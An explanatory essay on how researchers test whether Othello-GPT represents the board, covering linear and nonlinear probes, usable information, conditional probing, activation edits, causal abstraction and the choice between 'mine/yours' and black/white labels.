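None of the Othello studies discussed here reports a description length, but measuring it might have revealed the problem that selectivity would have missed. Garg's nonlinear probes, trained on little data, were much less accurate with absolute labels than with relative ones. Li and colleagues' probes had far more training data and did well even with absolute labels. A probe apparently needs more examples to learn the absolute labels, which would make the online code for those labels longer.

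How large the difference looks would depend on the amount of data. Alice and Bob have to learn the conversion to colours only once, and a program can generate as many Othello games as they like. Over 20 million games, the conversion would add close to zero bits per label. Description length also doesn't tell us how simple a probe has to be before a property counts as represented.

### Information for a particular reader

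Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead specify what the reader can compute. In their example, intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone else.

Let V be the set of predictors that a reader can use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an input X and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average cost that any predictor in V can reach:

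H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who has no input. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Mutual information, the measure that Pimentel and colleagues use, is the special case of usable information in which V contains every possible function. For certain linear predictors of a numerical quantity, usable information equals R² multiplied by the quantity's variance.

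Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Decrypting a message, for example, makes it more usable to ordinary readers. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing can make existing information more usable without creating new information, so the inequality still holds for mutual information. Similarly, Othello-GPT can't add information about the board to the moves, but it can put the moves into a form that a linear probe can read.

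#### Zero bits or one bit

The colour of a disc shows how much the choice of reader matters. Suppose m (whose disc it is) and s (whose turn it is), each +1 or −1 as before, are independent and equally likely to take either value. The disc is black when ms = +1, so a reader with no input has 1 bit of uncertainty about its colour. The pair (m, s) determines the colour, so its mutual information with the colour is also 1 bit.

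A linear reader computes a score z = am + bs + c and converts it into a probability that the disc is black. The cost of the true colour, in bits, is then

log₂(1 + e^(−msz))

This is a convex function of msz, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average of msz. Since m² and s² are always 1, that average is

E[msz] = aE[s] + bE[m] + cE[ms] = 0

The average loss is therefore at least log₂ 2 = 1 bit for any a, b and c. The linear probe does no better than a guess made without the input, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

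A probe with two hidden units can compute |m + s| − 1, which equals ms. If its score is this value times a positive number k, its log loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)). The loss is about 0.01 bits for k = 5 and approaches zero as k grows, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

| Label | Mutual information | Usable by a linear reader | Usable by a two-layer reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine or yours | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
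| Black or white | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In this idealised case, the question of whether the activations "contain" the disc's colour has no answer until we specify what kind of decoder reads them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that a highly nonlinear code can have high total information but low usable information.

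There is also a practical reason to limit the probe. Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimating usable information, and the bound is tighter for simpler sets of predictors.

#### What the activations add

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They imagine a representation that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number. This representation would have as much mutual information with the sentence's grammar as BERT's does, but would be far less useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing.

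They also improve on the usual way of comparing a representation with a baseline B, such as word vectors without context. Researchers had normally trained one probe on each and subtracted the scores. But suppose a representation encoded only the unusual uses of words, such as "walk" as a noun. It would score worse than the baseline, even though it adds something that the baseline lacks. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

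gain = score(B and the representation) − score(B alone)

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo's two contextual layers with linear probes. When they scored each layer and the word vectors separately on a set of 17 tags and subtracted, the first layer had 0.20 bits more than the word vectors and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The first layer still had slightly more usable information about grammar, but half of its apparent lead over the second had come from information that the word vectors already provided. Hewitt and Liang had suspected something like this when they compared the layers' selectivities.

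Garg did much the same for Othello by giving linear probes both the record of disc placements and the activations, which helped only with relative labels. But conditional probing still depends on the choice of reader. In the example above, a linear reader that already has s gains 0 bits about the colour from m. Two linear readers, one for Black's turns and one for White's, like Nanda's separate probes, would gain the whole bit.

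Garg adds that a conditional gain is hard to interpret without the headroom. In an experiment with transformers that estimate an effect from several noisy studies, a change in the data reduced the gain from 0.58 to 0.31, but it also reduced the headroom from 0.62 to 0.33. The probes recovered about 95% of the headroom in both cases, so the smaller gain is not evidence that the representation became worse.

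### Who should the reader be?

Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and they deliberately don't say which choice is correct. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they train classifiers to decode what a person is seeing from brain activity. They usually choose linear classifiers, and one argument for this is that linear classifiers resemble how the brain reads its own signals. Roughly, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and responds if the total is large enough. If a linear classifier can tell two patterns of activity apart, a neuron that received the same signals presumably could too.

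In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the "decoder's dictum", the principle that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They think the dictum is false because researchers rarely know what information a classifier relies on. It may not be the information the brain uses, even if the classifier and the brain read in a similar way.

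Their main example is the primary visual cortex, where columns of neurons respond to lines at particular angles. The columns are about 2 mm across in humans, too small for a typical brain scan to resolve. Yet linear classifiers can decode the angle of a pattern from the scans. The classifiers might be using slight irregularities in how the scan samples the columns, biases in how the cortex maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the image. Ritchie and colleagues regard some of these as artefacts of the data rather than facts about what the brain represents.

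Accuracy can also be misleading about where a feature is represented. Classifiers decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from an area called MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

Decoding can even succeed when the labels use a different coding scheme from the system's. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. A systematic rule connects the two schemes, much as knowing whose turn it is lets you translate between "mine" and "yours" and black and white.

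Probing a transformer avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers can record every activation exactly, so they aren't limited by a scanner's resolution, and they know which operations the next layer performs. But a linear probe may still rely on something that is only correlated with the information the network uses.

### What can the next layer read?

A linear probe takes weighted sums of the residual stream. The attention heads and MLP in Othello-GPT's next layer also start with weighted sums, apart from a step that rescales the stream, so the probe tests for information that the layer can read immediately.

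The next layer can also do more than a linear probe. Its MLP has the same basic structure as a nonlinear probe, with 2,048 hidden units between two sets of weights. Converting relative labels into colours takes two to four hidden units per square, or 128 to 256 for the whole board, which is at most an eighth of the MLP. The next layer could therefore compute anything that a small nonlinear probe of this kind computes. But if each square has its own probe with more than 32 hidden units, the 64 probes together have more hidden units than the MLP, and the comparison fails.

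This is a reasonable defence of the 2022 probes, but it sets a very generous standard. If a network represents whatever its next layer could compute, it represents every feature one layer before computing it. If we count whatever all the remaining layers could compute, "represents" means little more than "has the information needed to compute". Othello-GPT would then represent the legal moves after its first layer, because the later layers work them out.

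A linear probe's success is better evidence than a nonlinear probe's that the network has already computed a feature, because a linear probe can do much less computation itself. Nanda argues that if representations are linear and a linear probe can find a feature, the model has already computed it. This isn't quite guaranteed, because the probe could still be computing the feature as a weighted sum of many simpler ones.

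The right limit on a probe's complexity also depends on the layer. After the eighth layer there are no more MLPs, and the network only rescales the vector and takes weighted sums to score the possible moves. A nonlinear probe at that point can compute things that the network's remaining steps cannot.

Even a perfect match between the probe and the next layer would show only that the network could read the information. For example, it could read absolute colour but apparently doesn't. If the activations contain m and s, any later MLP could combine them, but the failure of linear probes with absolute labels suggests that no MLP writes the result into the residual stream. An MLP might still compute a colour in its hidden units and use it immediately without writing it to the residual stream, and probes on the stream would miss this.

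The network's weights can provide more direct evidence of what it reads. Nanda compared the directions from his linear probe with the input weights of neuron 1393, which he had found by activation patching. The weights seem to match the diagonal pattern suggested by the neuron's activity, and to add the condition that C0 is empty. This comparison is easy with a linear probe, because each state of a square has its own direction, and much harder with a nonlinear one. The comparison shows what the neuron is wired to detect, but not how much the network's moves depend on that neuron.

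### Do networks store features linearly?

Using only linear probes makes sense if networks store features linearly. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this hypothesis. In the weak version, networks store some features as directions, and in the strong version, they store all features that way.

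Othello-GPT and the MetaOthello networks of 2026 clearly support the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version is less certain, and Barez and colleagues still list linear representation among the field's core hypotheses in their 2026 survey.

Csordás and colleagues found a counterexample to the strong version in gated recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and keep a single vector as their memory. They trained networks with memories of 48 to 1,024 numbers to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. Even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

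The largest networks stored each position in its own part of the vector space, as the linear hypothesis predicts. The smallest ones used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and marked its position by size. In a simplified version, the memory of the sequence a, b, c would be

h = e_a + 0.1e_b + 0.01e_c

where e_a, e_b and e_c are the vectors for the three symbols. The largest term is a, so the network outputs a first. It then receives its own output as its next input and removes a from the memory, which leaves b as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. No direction stands for "b is in second place", so a linear probe has nothing to find.

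They tested the explanation by replacing one or more symbols in the memory and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. In networks with a memory of 64 numbers, edits based on a separate linear space for each position never worked, while edits that scaled each symbol's vector according to its position worked 87% of the time.

Csordás and colleagues trained a linear probe and a nonlinear one, a perceptron, to read the whole sequence from the 64-number memory in one step, and both failed. Probes that removed each symbol before reading the next succeeded, including one designed for onion representations that was 98% accurate. The network plainly stored the sequence and used it, but read it in several steps. A simple probe would have been misleading here, and so would a moderately powerful one of the wrong kind. It seems better to model the probe on the part of the network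 that reads the information than to make it as simple as possible.

It's unclear how often larger networks use such codes. Onion representations suit a task in which the network needs the symbols strictly in order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't look for them in transformers. They think the small networks used them for lack of space, because those networks had to store 270 combinations (30 symbols in nine positions) in as few as 48 numbers. Othello-GPT has only 192 combinations of square and state to store in 512 numbers, so it is probably under much less pressure to compress the board. Large language models might be under more pressure than Othello-GPT, since they have to represent an enormous number of features.

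Linear probes can also succeed where one might expect them to fail. In a forum post, Sam Marks reported that they can read XORs of features from the activations of language models. This might seem to show that the models compute these XORs for some purpose, but they could also be by-products. Take a single hidden unit that is active only when Black is to move and the disc belongs to Black:

ReLU(m + s) = ½(1 + m + s + ms)

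The unit's output contains the product ms, which gives the disc's colour. If the unit writes it into the residual stream, a linear probe in a later layer can subtract m and s and read the colour, even if the network uses the unit for something else.

Almost any unit that responds to a combination of two features will add some of their XOR in this way. Linear probes with absolute labels fail, which suggests that few of Othello-GPT's neurons combine the owner of a disc with whether Black or White is to move. This is expected, since the network can find every legal move from relative labels alone.

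## Do interventions show that the network itself uses the board?

Li and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's activations until their probe decoded a different board. In at least 94% of cases, the network's top-ranked moves then exactly matched the new board's legal moves. Unlike probe accuracy alone, this is evidence that the network uses the board.

### Why information can go unused

Training penalises a network only for wrong predictions, so information that doesn't make predictions worse can stay in the activations. It tends to stay in a residual stream, because each layer only adds to the vector and could remove something only by adding its exact opposite. This is presumably why Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy's probes could read a grammatical property that was useless for their networks' task.

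Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical information from the language model BERT to test whether the model uses it. They trained linear classifiers to find a grammatical property in BERT's vectors, erased the directions that the classifiers relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could find the property. They then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting missing words. The drop in accuracy didn't correlate with how accurately a probe had decoded the property before it was erased.

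*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* describes networks with one to eight layers. The one-layer network chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from it, but editing that board didn't steer the network's moves. Edits worked about as well in a four-layer network as in the eight-layer one. Even in the eight-layer network, edits to either of the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were close to their most accurate there.

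Editing the board after the last layer fails because only the weighted sums that turn the layer's output into scores remain, and they aren't enough to work out which moves outflank a disc. In a one-layer network, every such edit comes after the last layer, so it was almost bound to fail, and its failure doesn't show whether the network used parts of the board inside that layer.

### Editing the board through the nonlinear probe

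Li and colleagues needed an edit that changes one square and leaves the rest of the board alone. Their method works like this:

1. Choose a partial game with board B, and a square to change. Call the altered board B′. It might be the same as B except that the disc on E6 is black instead of white.
2. Run the network up to a chosen layer and take the vector x for the latest move.
3. Measure the cross-entropy loss L between the probe's prediction and B′. In ordinary training, gradient descent would change the probe's weights to reduce this loss. Here the probe stays fixed and gradient descent changes the activations instead:

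x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

4. Repeat this step, whose size is set by α, until the probe reports the new state of the square.
5. Run the next layer on the edited vector, edit the result in the same way with that layer's probe, and continue to the last layer.
6. Count the legal moves on B′. If there are N, compare them with the network's N top-ranked moves. The error is the number of illegal moves in the top N plus the number of legal moves missing from it.

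"Emergent World Representations" tested these edits on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. Starting the edits after the fourth layer worked best, with an average error of 0.12 on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without edits, the network's predictions averaged errors of 2.68 and 2.59 against the legal moves of the altered boards.

The network's list always contains as many moves as there are legal moves, so each illegal move in it displaces a legal one and adds 2 to the error count. An average error of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of the cases contained a mistake. For the unreachable boards, the figure is at most 3%.

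No game in the training data can have produced the unreachable boards, so the network can't have memorised which moves follow them. It has to combine the edited square with the other squares, as the rules require.

Li and colleagues also edited squares one at a time to see which ones affected the probability of the network's top move. For the network trained on random legal games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. If the move outflanked several discs in a row, only the one next to the new disc mattered, which follows from the rules. Suppose a new disc outflanks two opposing discs. Changing the nearer one to the mover's colour leaves nothing to outflank in that direction, while changing the farther one shortens the row but keeps the move legal.

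In the network trained on championship games, by contrast, many squares unrelated to legality also affected the top move, probably because strong players' choices depend on much more of the board.

### Replacing the gradient with one vector

Once they had a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty", Nanda and colleagues could edit the board much more simply. To give a disc to the player about to move, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, v, to the residual stream at each layer:

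x′ = x + αv

Here α is a scaling factor. The edit needs no gradient descent, and it can also erase a disc if v is the "empty" direction.

Nanda and colleagues had found that a linear probe can read which discs the latest move flipped, so they also tried subtracting this "flipped" direction for one of those discs. This should have the same effect on the network's moves as leaving that disc unflipped.

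The table gives the average errors. The last column gives the smallest possible share of cases in which all the top-ranked moves were right, calculated from the averages as above.

| Edit | Method | No edit | After edit | Entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board | Gradient, nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 | 94% |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable board | Gradient, nonlinear probe | 2.59 | 0.06 | 97% |
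| Change a disc's colour | Add one vector | 2.72 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Erase a disc | Gradient, nonlinear probe | 2.73 | 0.11 | 94% |
| Erase a disc | Add one vector | 2.73 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Undo the latest flip of a disc | Subtract one vector | 1.69 | 0.49 | 76% |

Adding a vector works about as well as gradient descent for changing a disc's colour and better for erasing a disc. Using it to undo a flip is still far better than no edit but less reliable, possibly because the network also stores the disc's current owner, which this edit doesn't change.

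### Could the edits have forced the right answer?

Gradient descent through a flexible probe can in principle push the activations almost anywhere. A similar technique can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph through pixel changes too small for people to notice. If Li and colleagues' edits had only made the probe misclassify the activations in this way, their success might seem to mean very little.

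An edit that changed only the probe's output would have left the network's moves alone or changed them haphazardly. The probe learned from labelled boards, not legal moves, and the loss that drives the edit measures only whether the probe outputs B′. The probe therefore contributes a new state for one square, and only the network's remaining layers can work out how that changes the legal moves.

An edit is also unlikely to produce the right moves by accident. Changing one square alters the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average, so most of the set must stay the same. Suppose that 10 of 30 empty squares are legal moves, and that an edit should make one of them illegal and one of the other 20 legal. There are 10 × 20 = 200 possible exchanges and only one is correct, so an edit that made one at random would succeed 0.5% of the time.

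A subtler version of the objection is that a probe might detect a disc partly from its consequences. If a white disc on some square often makes a neighbouring move legal, the probe could use the network's signal for that move to infer the disc. Editing through the probe would then change that signal directly, without the network needing to use the board.

Nanda and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this because it adds the same direction for a given square in every game. For example, C0, D1 and E2, in Nanda's labelling, lie on the diagonal he found with neuron 1393. If C0 is empty and the mover has a disc on E2, changing D1 to "yours" should make C0 a legal move. If E2 is empty, the same change shouldn't make C0 legal along that diagonal. A fixed vector that acted directly on the score for C0 would raise that score equally in both cases. To get both right, the network has to combine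 the edited square with the state of E2.

Both studies compare the edited network only with the unedited one. Adding random vectors of the same size, or the directions for the wrong squares, would have been a useful control, showing how much a disturbance of that size changes the network's ranking of moves. Still, a random disturbance seems unlikely to produce the correct new moves so often.

Li and colleagues checked whether an edit might change other squares by mistake. They added a penalty for changing the probe's predictions elsewhere on the board and tried nine strengths. The errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77, compared with 0.22 without the penalty, so the penalty didn't clearly help. They ran this test with edits starting after the fifth layer, which they describe in the appendix as the best place to start. The error of 0.12 for edits starting after the fourth layer suggests that the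 main text is right about where to start and the appendix is wrong.

### Why success didn't show that the code was nonlinear

Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe can move the activations along a linear feature, so steering the network with such a probe doesn't show that the network uses the nonlinear features the probe detects. Before he found the linear probe, Nanda had counted the successful edits as moderate evidence that the network stores the board nonlinearly.

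Suppose that the probe computes a disc's colour as c = ms (+1 for black), where m is again whose disc it is and s is whose turn it is. Then

∂c/∂m = s

To turn a white disc black, gradient descent has to raise c, which it does by raising m when Black is to move and lowering m when White is. Both changes move the activations along the line between "yours" and "mine" that Nanda and colleagues later used, and the nonlinear part of the probe only determines the direction along that line.

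The gradient has a second part, ∂c/∂s = m, so the edit may also disturb the network's record of whose turn it is. That would change the colours a probe outputs for all the other discs. It might have little effect on the network's predictions, though, because legal moves depend only on the relative labels. This could also be why penalising changes to other squares didn't help, but nobody seems to have checked.

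The edits are therefore evidence that the network uses the information from which the probe computes the board. They don't show that the network performs the same computation as the probe, or that it uses the categories black and white.

### Why one edit isn't enough

Li and colleagues had to repeat their edit at several layers. In one example, they changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the network stopped reversing it.

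This happens because they edited only the vector for the latest move. The attention heads in the next layer still read the unedited vectors for earlier moves, which contain evidence for the original board. Nanda and colleagues also found that the moves changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that the network can repair its computation after a disturbance, as researchers have observed in language models.

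According to Li and colleagues, edits that start too early interfere with layers that haven't yet formed a reliable board. Edits limited to the last layers change the board that the probe decodes, but the network has too little computation left to use the new board and predicts moves for the old one. This second failure suggests that the edits don't work by acting directly on the scores for the moves, because the last layers should then be the easiest place to make them.

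*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports some success with edits to a single layer, mainly in the middle of the network. It used a different test, which changed the network's activations after one possible next move, A, to match the board after another, B, and checked whether the network's scores for the following move became similar to its scores after B. The test measured the similarity of all the scores, averaged over 50 games, so an edit could count as fairly successful without producing exactly the right set of legal moves.

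Having to repeat the edit at several layers means that the board is represented in more than one place, not that the network doesn't use it. An edit at one layer conflicts with other evidence about the board. Editing successive layers overrides that evidence, but it doesn't show which layer normally uses the board or how much that layer relies on it.

### Correct moves before a correct board

If Othello-GPT computed the whole board before deriving its moves from it, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their linear probes got all 64 squares right. They then applied the network's final scoring weights to each layer's output and looked for the earliest layer at which the top-ranked moves were all legal.

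From about move 30, the predicted moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the decoded board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. In some positions, the probes did not decode a completely correct board at any layer, although the network still predicted legal moves.

A network may not need all 64 squares to find the legal moves, so Nanda and colleagues tried two weaker standards. They looked for the first layer with at least 90% of the board right, and for the first layer with the right states for a minimum set of squares that make each legal move playable. Under both standards, the moves still sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board late in the game.

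They suggest that the network uses simpler rules near the end of the game. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so it may be enough to check that the square is empty and that certain discs surround it. The network could use such rules alongside the board, or make a rough guess in its early layers and refine it with the board in later layers. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. It's unclear whether the network tracks the board less accurately because it has simpler rules, or learned those rules because it tracks the board poorly.

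The board still matters in these positions. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on 1,000 positions after move 30, the average error was 0.112, compared with 1.988 without an edit, so at least 94% of cases had no errors. If the network relied only on rules that didn't involve the edited square, the edits would have had no effect.

The single-layer edits in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* worked mostly early in the game, and the paper suggests the network might rely on "surface statistics" later. The two results are compatible if the network combines the board with simpler rules, because the other evidence might outweigh an edit at one layer but not edits at every layer. In that case, Nanda and colleagues' result shows that the board can determine the network's moves late in the game, but overstates how much the board normally contributes.

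### Discs that don't matter yet

Editing a disc in the network's activations can show whether the network uses it only if changing that disc would change which moves are legal. At any point in a game, many discs don't affect which moves are legal next. If the network represents these discs anyway, we need to explain how that is useful.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied how training produces such information. The vector for move 20 helps to predict move 21, but attention heads can also read it when the network predicts move 40. Training can therefore adjust the vector to help later predictions, an effect they call pre-caching. The network also uses the same weights at every move, so if it learns to track a disc at moves where this is useful, it will tend to track it at other moves too.

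A disc counts as useful here if changing its owner would change the legal next moves. In a new 6-layer Othello network trained on 5.12 million games, linear probes read the useful discs more accurately than the others, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and game order, and measured how each part of the training signal moved the activations towards the final board representation. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for this influence, where positive numbers mean that the signal helped to build the representation.

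| Source of the training signal | Useful discs | Other discs |
|---|---|---|
| The next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later moves that read this vector | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Weights shared with other positions | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Predicting the next move helped the network learn to represent the discs that affect that move but had no clear effect on learning the others. The network learned those because later predictions could use them and because of the shared weights. These discs can therefore be useful to the network even though a test that measures only effects on the next move would miss them.

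In a separate experiment, Rofin and colleagues blocked the part of the training signal that flows back from later predictions. The network could still read earlier vectors, but training no longer adjusted those vectors to help with later moves. Probes recovered much less of the board from this network.

That fits the idea that the network keeps the board partly for later use. But the restricted network trained less stably and never predicted moves as well as the ordinary one. It may have represented less of the board simply because it was a worse network. Rofin and colleagues also used a smaller network than the original Othello-GPT and trained it with only one random seed, so the result needs repeating.

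### When causal tests become trivial

Interventions test the network's behaviour directly. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that they raise the same problem about complexity as probes do if the researcher can choose any method of editing.

In a framework called causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if the two respond to interventions in the same way. For example, the algorithm might have a variable for the owner of the disc on D1. A researcher runs the network on two games, with activations h₁ and h₂, and replaces the D1 part of h₁ with the D1 part of h₂. If the network implements the algorithm, its moves should be legal for the first board with D1 copied from the second.

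The activations don't come with a labelled D1 part, so the researcher uses an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to convert them into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for D1. The researcher swaps them and converts the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁) with the D1 coordinates of φ(h₂))

In practice, a computer finds φ by trying to make the network's output match the algorithm's after such swaps. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations or other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction, a suitable φ exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

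- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for lists of moves or strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. The second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, apart from rounding errors. The third seems to hold in practice for language models, though there are theoretical exceptions.

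The proof relies on the freedom to choose φ. If the activations identify the input, φ can in effect identify both games. Swapping coordinates then creates a combination that neither game produced, and φ⁻¹ can map this combination to any activations, including ones that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The network needn't contain the algorithm's variable, because φ does the computation instead. This is the causal version of the probe that computes the board by replaying the whole game.

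#### What happened in the experiments

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In their first task, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the network matched an algorithm that compares each pair separately well in early layers but much less well in the third. With nonlinear maps, it matched almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps were over 80% accurate even on a network with random weights.

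They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly even to models with random weights, and could also match it to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

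The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, even before the first step. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, as a good test of the model should. But they were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

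In the first task, every map failed for an algorithm that stores the first object and computes everything else later, scoring about 50% at best. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small for this case.

They call this a dilemma because both options have drawbacks. Linear maps can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, such as Csordás and colleagues' onion representations, while unrestricted maps can find any algorithm in any network. There is no agreed way to choose a map between these extremes, just as there was none for probes.

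#### Does a good map have to generalise?

Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, since φ may need a separate answer for every combination of inputs. One reply is to require that a map work in new situations. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. But their other maps worked on ordinary held-out examples, even in random networks, so the test examples have to differ from the training examples in a way that would make a map fail if it had only memorized the answers.

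Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an older one in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping links the states of the two. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy and the mapping needed stricter limits. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose limits would also lead to too many claims about what a system represents, and recommend studying the question through generalisation and prediction.

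The Othello edits do well by this standard. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary games, and the edits worked on boards that no ordinary game can reach. They also didn't train the probes to change the network's moves. They did adjust a few settings, such as the layer where the edits start, but this leaves far less room for overfitting than training a whole map on the network's output. If someone trained a powerful nonlinear map to make Othello-GPT's moves match an edited board, success would be much weaker evidence that the network uses the board.

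#### Linear maps can mislead too

Some risk remains even when φ is restricted to linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the rest of the model.

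A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman changes "is" to "are". The neuron that records gender is connected to nothing, yet the test seems to show that the model uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature. It joins a direction that carries information to an unrelated direction that controls the output. They report finding such features with linear maps in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

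The same thing could have happened in Othello-GPT only if the "mine" direction combined a record of the disc that the network doesn't use with another direction that changes the moves. A search for directions that produce the right moves might find such a combination. But Nanda and colleagues' probe was trained only to read the board, so nothing in its training favored including a direction that changes the moves but carries no information about the disc.

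As a further check, Nanda compared the probe with the input weights of neuron 1393, but only for that one neuron. Repeating the comparison for many more neurons would be a good test of whether the network also reads the directions that carry the board.

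## Is what the network represents the board?

The directions that steer Othello-GPT's moves stand for "mine", "yours" and "empty", but someone looking at an Othello board would describe the discs as black or white. The network may therefore represent and use something that becomes a board only once an experimenter labels it.

### Two codings of one position

If you know whose turn it is, you can work out each disc's colour from whether it belongs to the player to move or the opponent, and vice versa. The two codings therefore describe the same positions when the turn is known. Without the turn, a board coded by owner fits two coloured boards, which are identical except that black and white are swapped.

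If nobody has forfeited a turn, the relative board determines the colours by itself, although working them out requires counting all the discs. A game starts with four discs and Black to move, and every move adds a disc, so Black is to move when the number of discs is even and White when it is odd.

One reading of the relative coding is that the network represents the board but labels the discs differently from how we do. The colours in Othello are only names for the players, and the game would be the same with red and blue discs. The move list doesn't mention colours, and "Black" means whoever moved first.

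The other reading is that the network represents who owns each disc and the probe computes the colour. Suppose a walker knows that a church is on her left and that she is facing east. She can work out that the church is to the north, but until she does, she has only the two facts from which it follows. Similarly, Othello-GPT seems to represent who owns each disc and whose turn it is, without separately representing the disc's colour.

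These readings differ only in how they interpret the activations, and I think each is right about a different claim. The evidence supports the claim that Othello-GPT represents which squares hold the opponent's discs, but not that it represents E4 as black, because the nonlinear probe probably computed the colour. This counts against a representation of the board only if colour is an essential part of the board, and nothing in the rules makes it one. A relative board is enough to find the legal moves, flip discs and count the score.

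### Whose features are the natural ones?

Black and white seemed the sensible labels to the people who designed the first probes. Nanda and colleagues write that, in hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are sensible for a game that treats both players alike. They take the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

They illustrate the problem with an example that Wattenberg contributed. Suppose that a network has a perfect model of the physical world and computes the gravitational force between two objects:

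F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

In Newton's formula for gravity, Gm₁m₂/r², m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Suppose researchers find a neuron whose activation is the squared distance. They could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity the formula needs. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

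The Othello case is harder than this example. Distance and squared distance determine each other, whereas ownership determines colour only with the help of the turn. This makes a large difference to a linear probe. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in r that a linear probe can explain from r² is

R² = Cov(r, r²)² / (Var(r) × Var(r²)) = (1/12)² / (1/12 × 4/45) ≈ 0.94

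If the four combinations of ownership and turn are equally common, a linear probe that has only those two features explains none of the variation in colour. Choosing the wrong feature would therefore make the probe slightly worse in the gravity example but useless in Othello, even though the experimenter's feature is only one simple step away from the network's.

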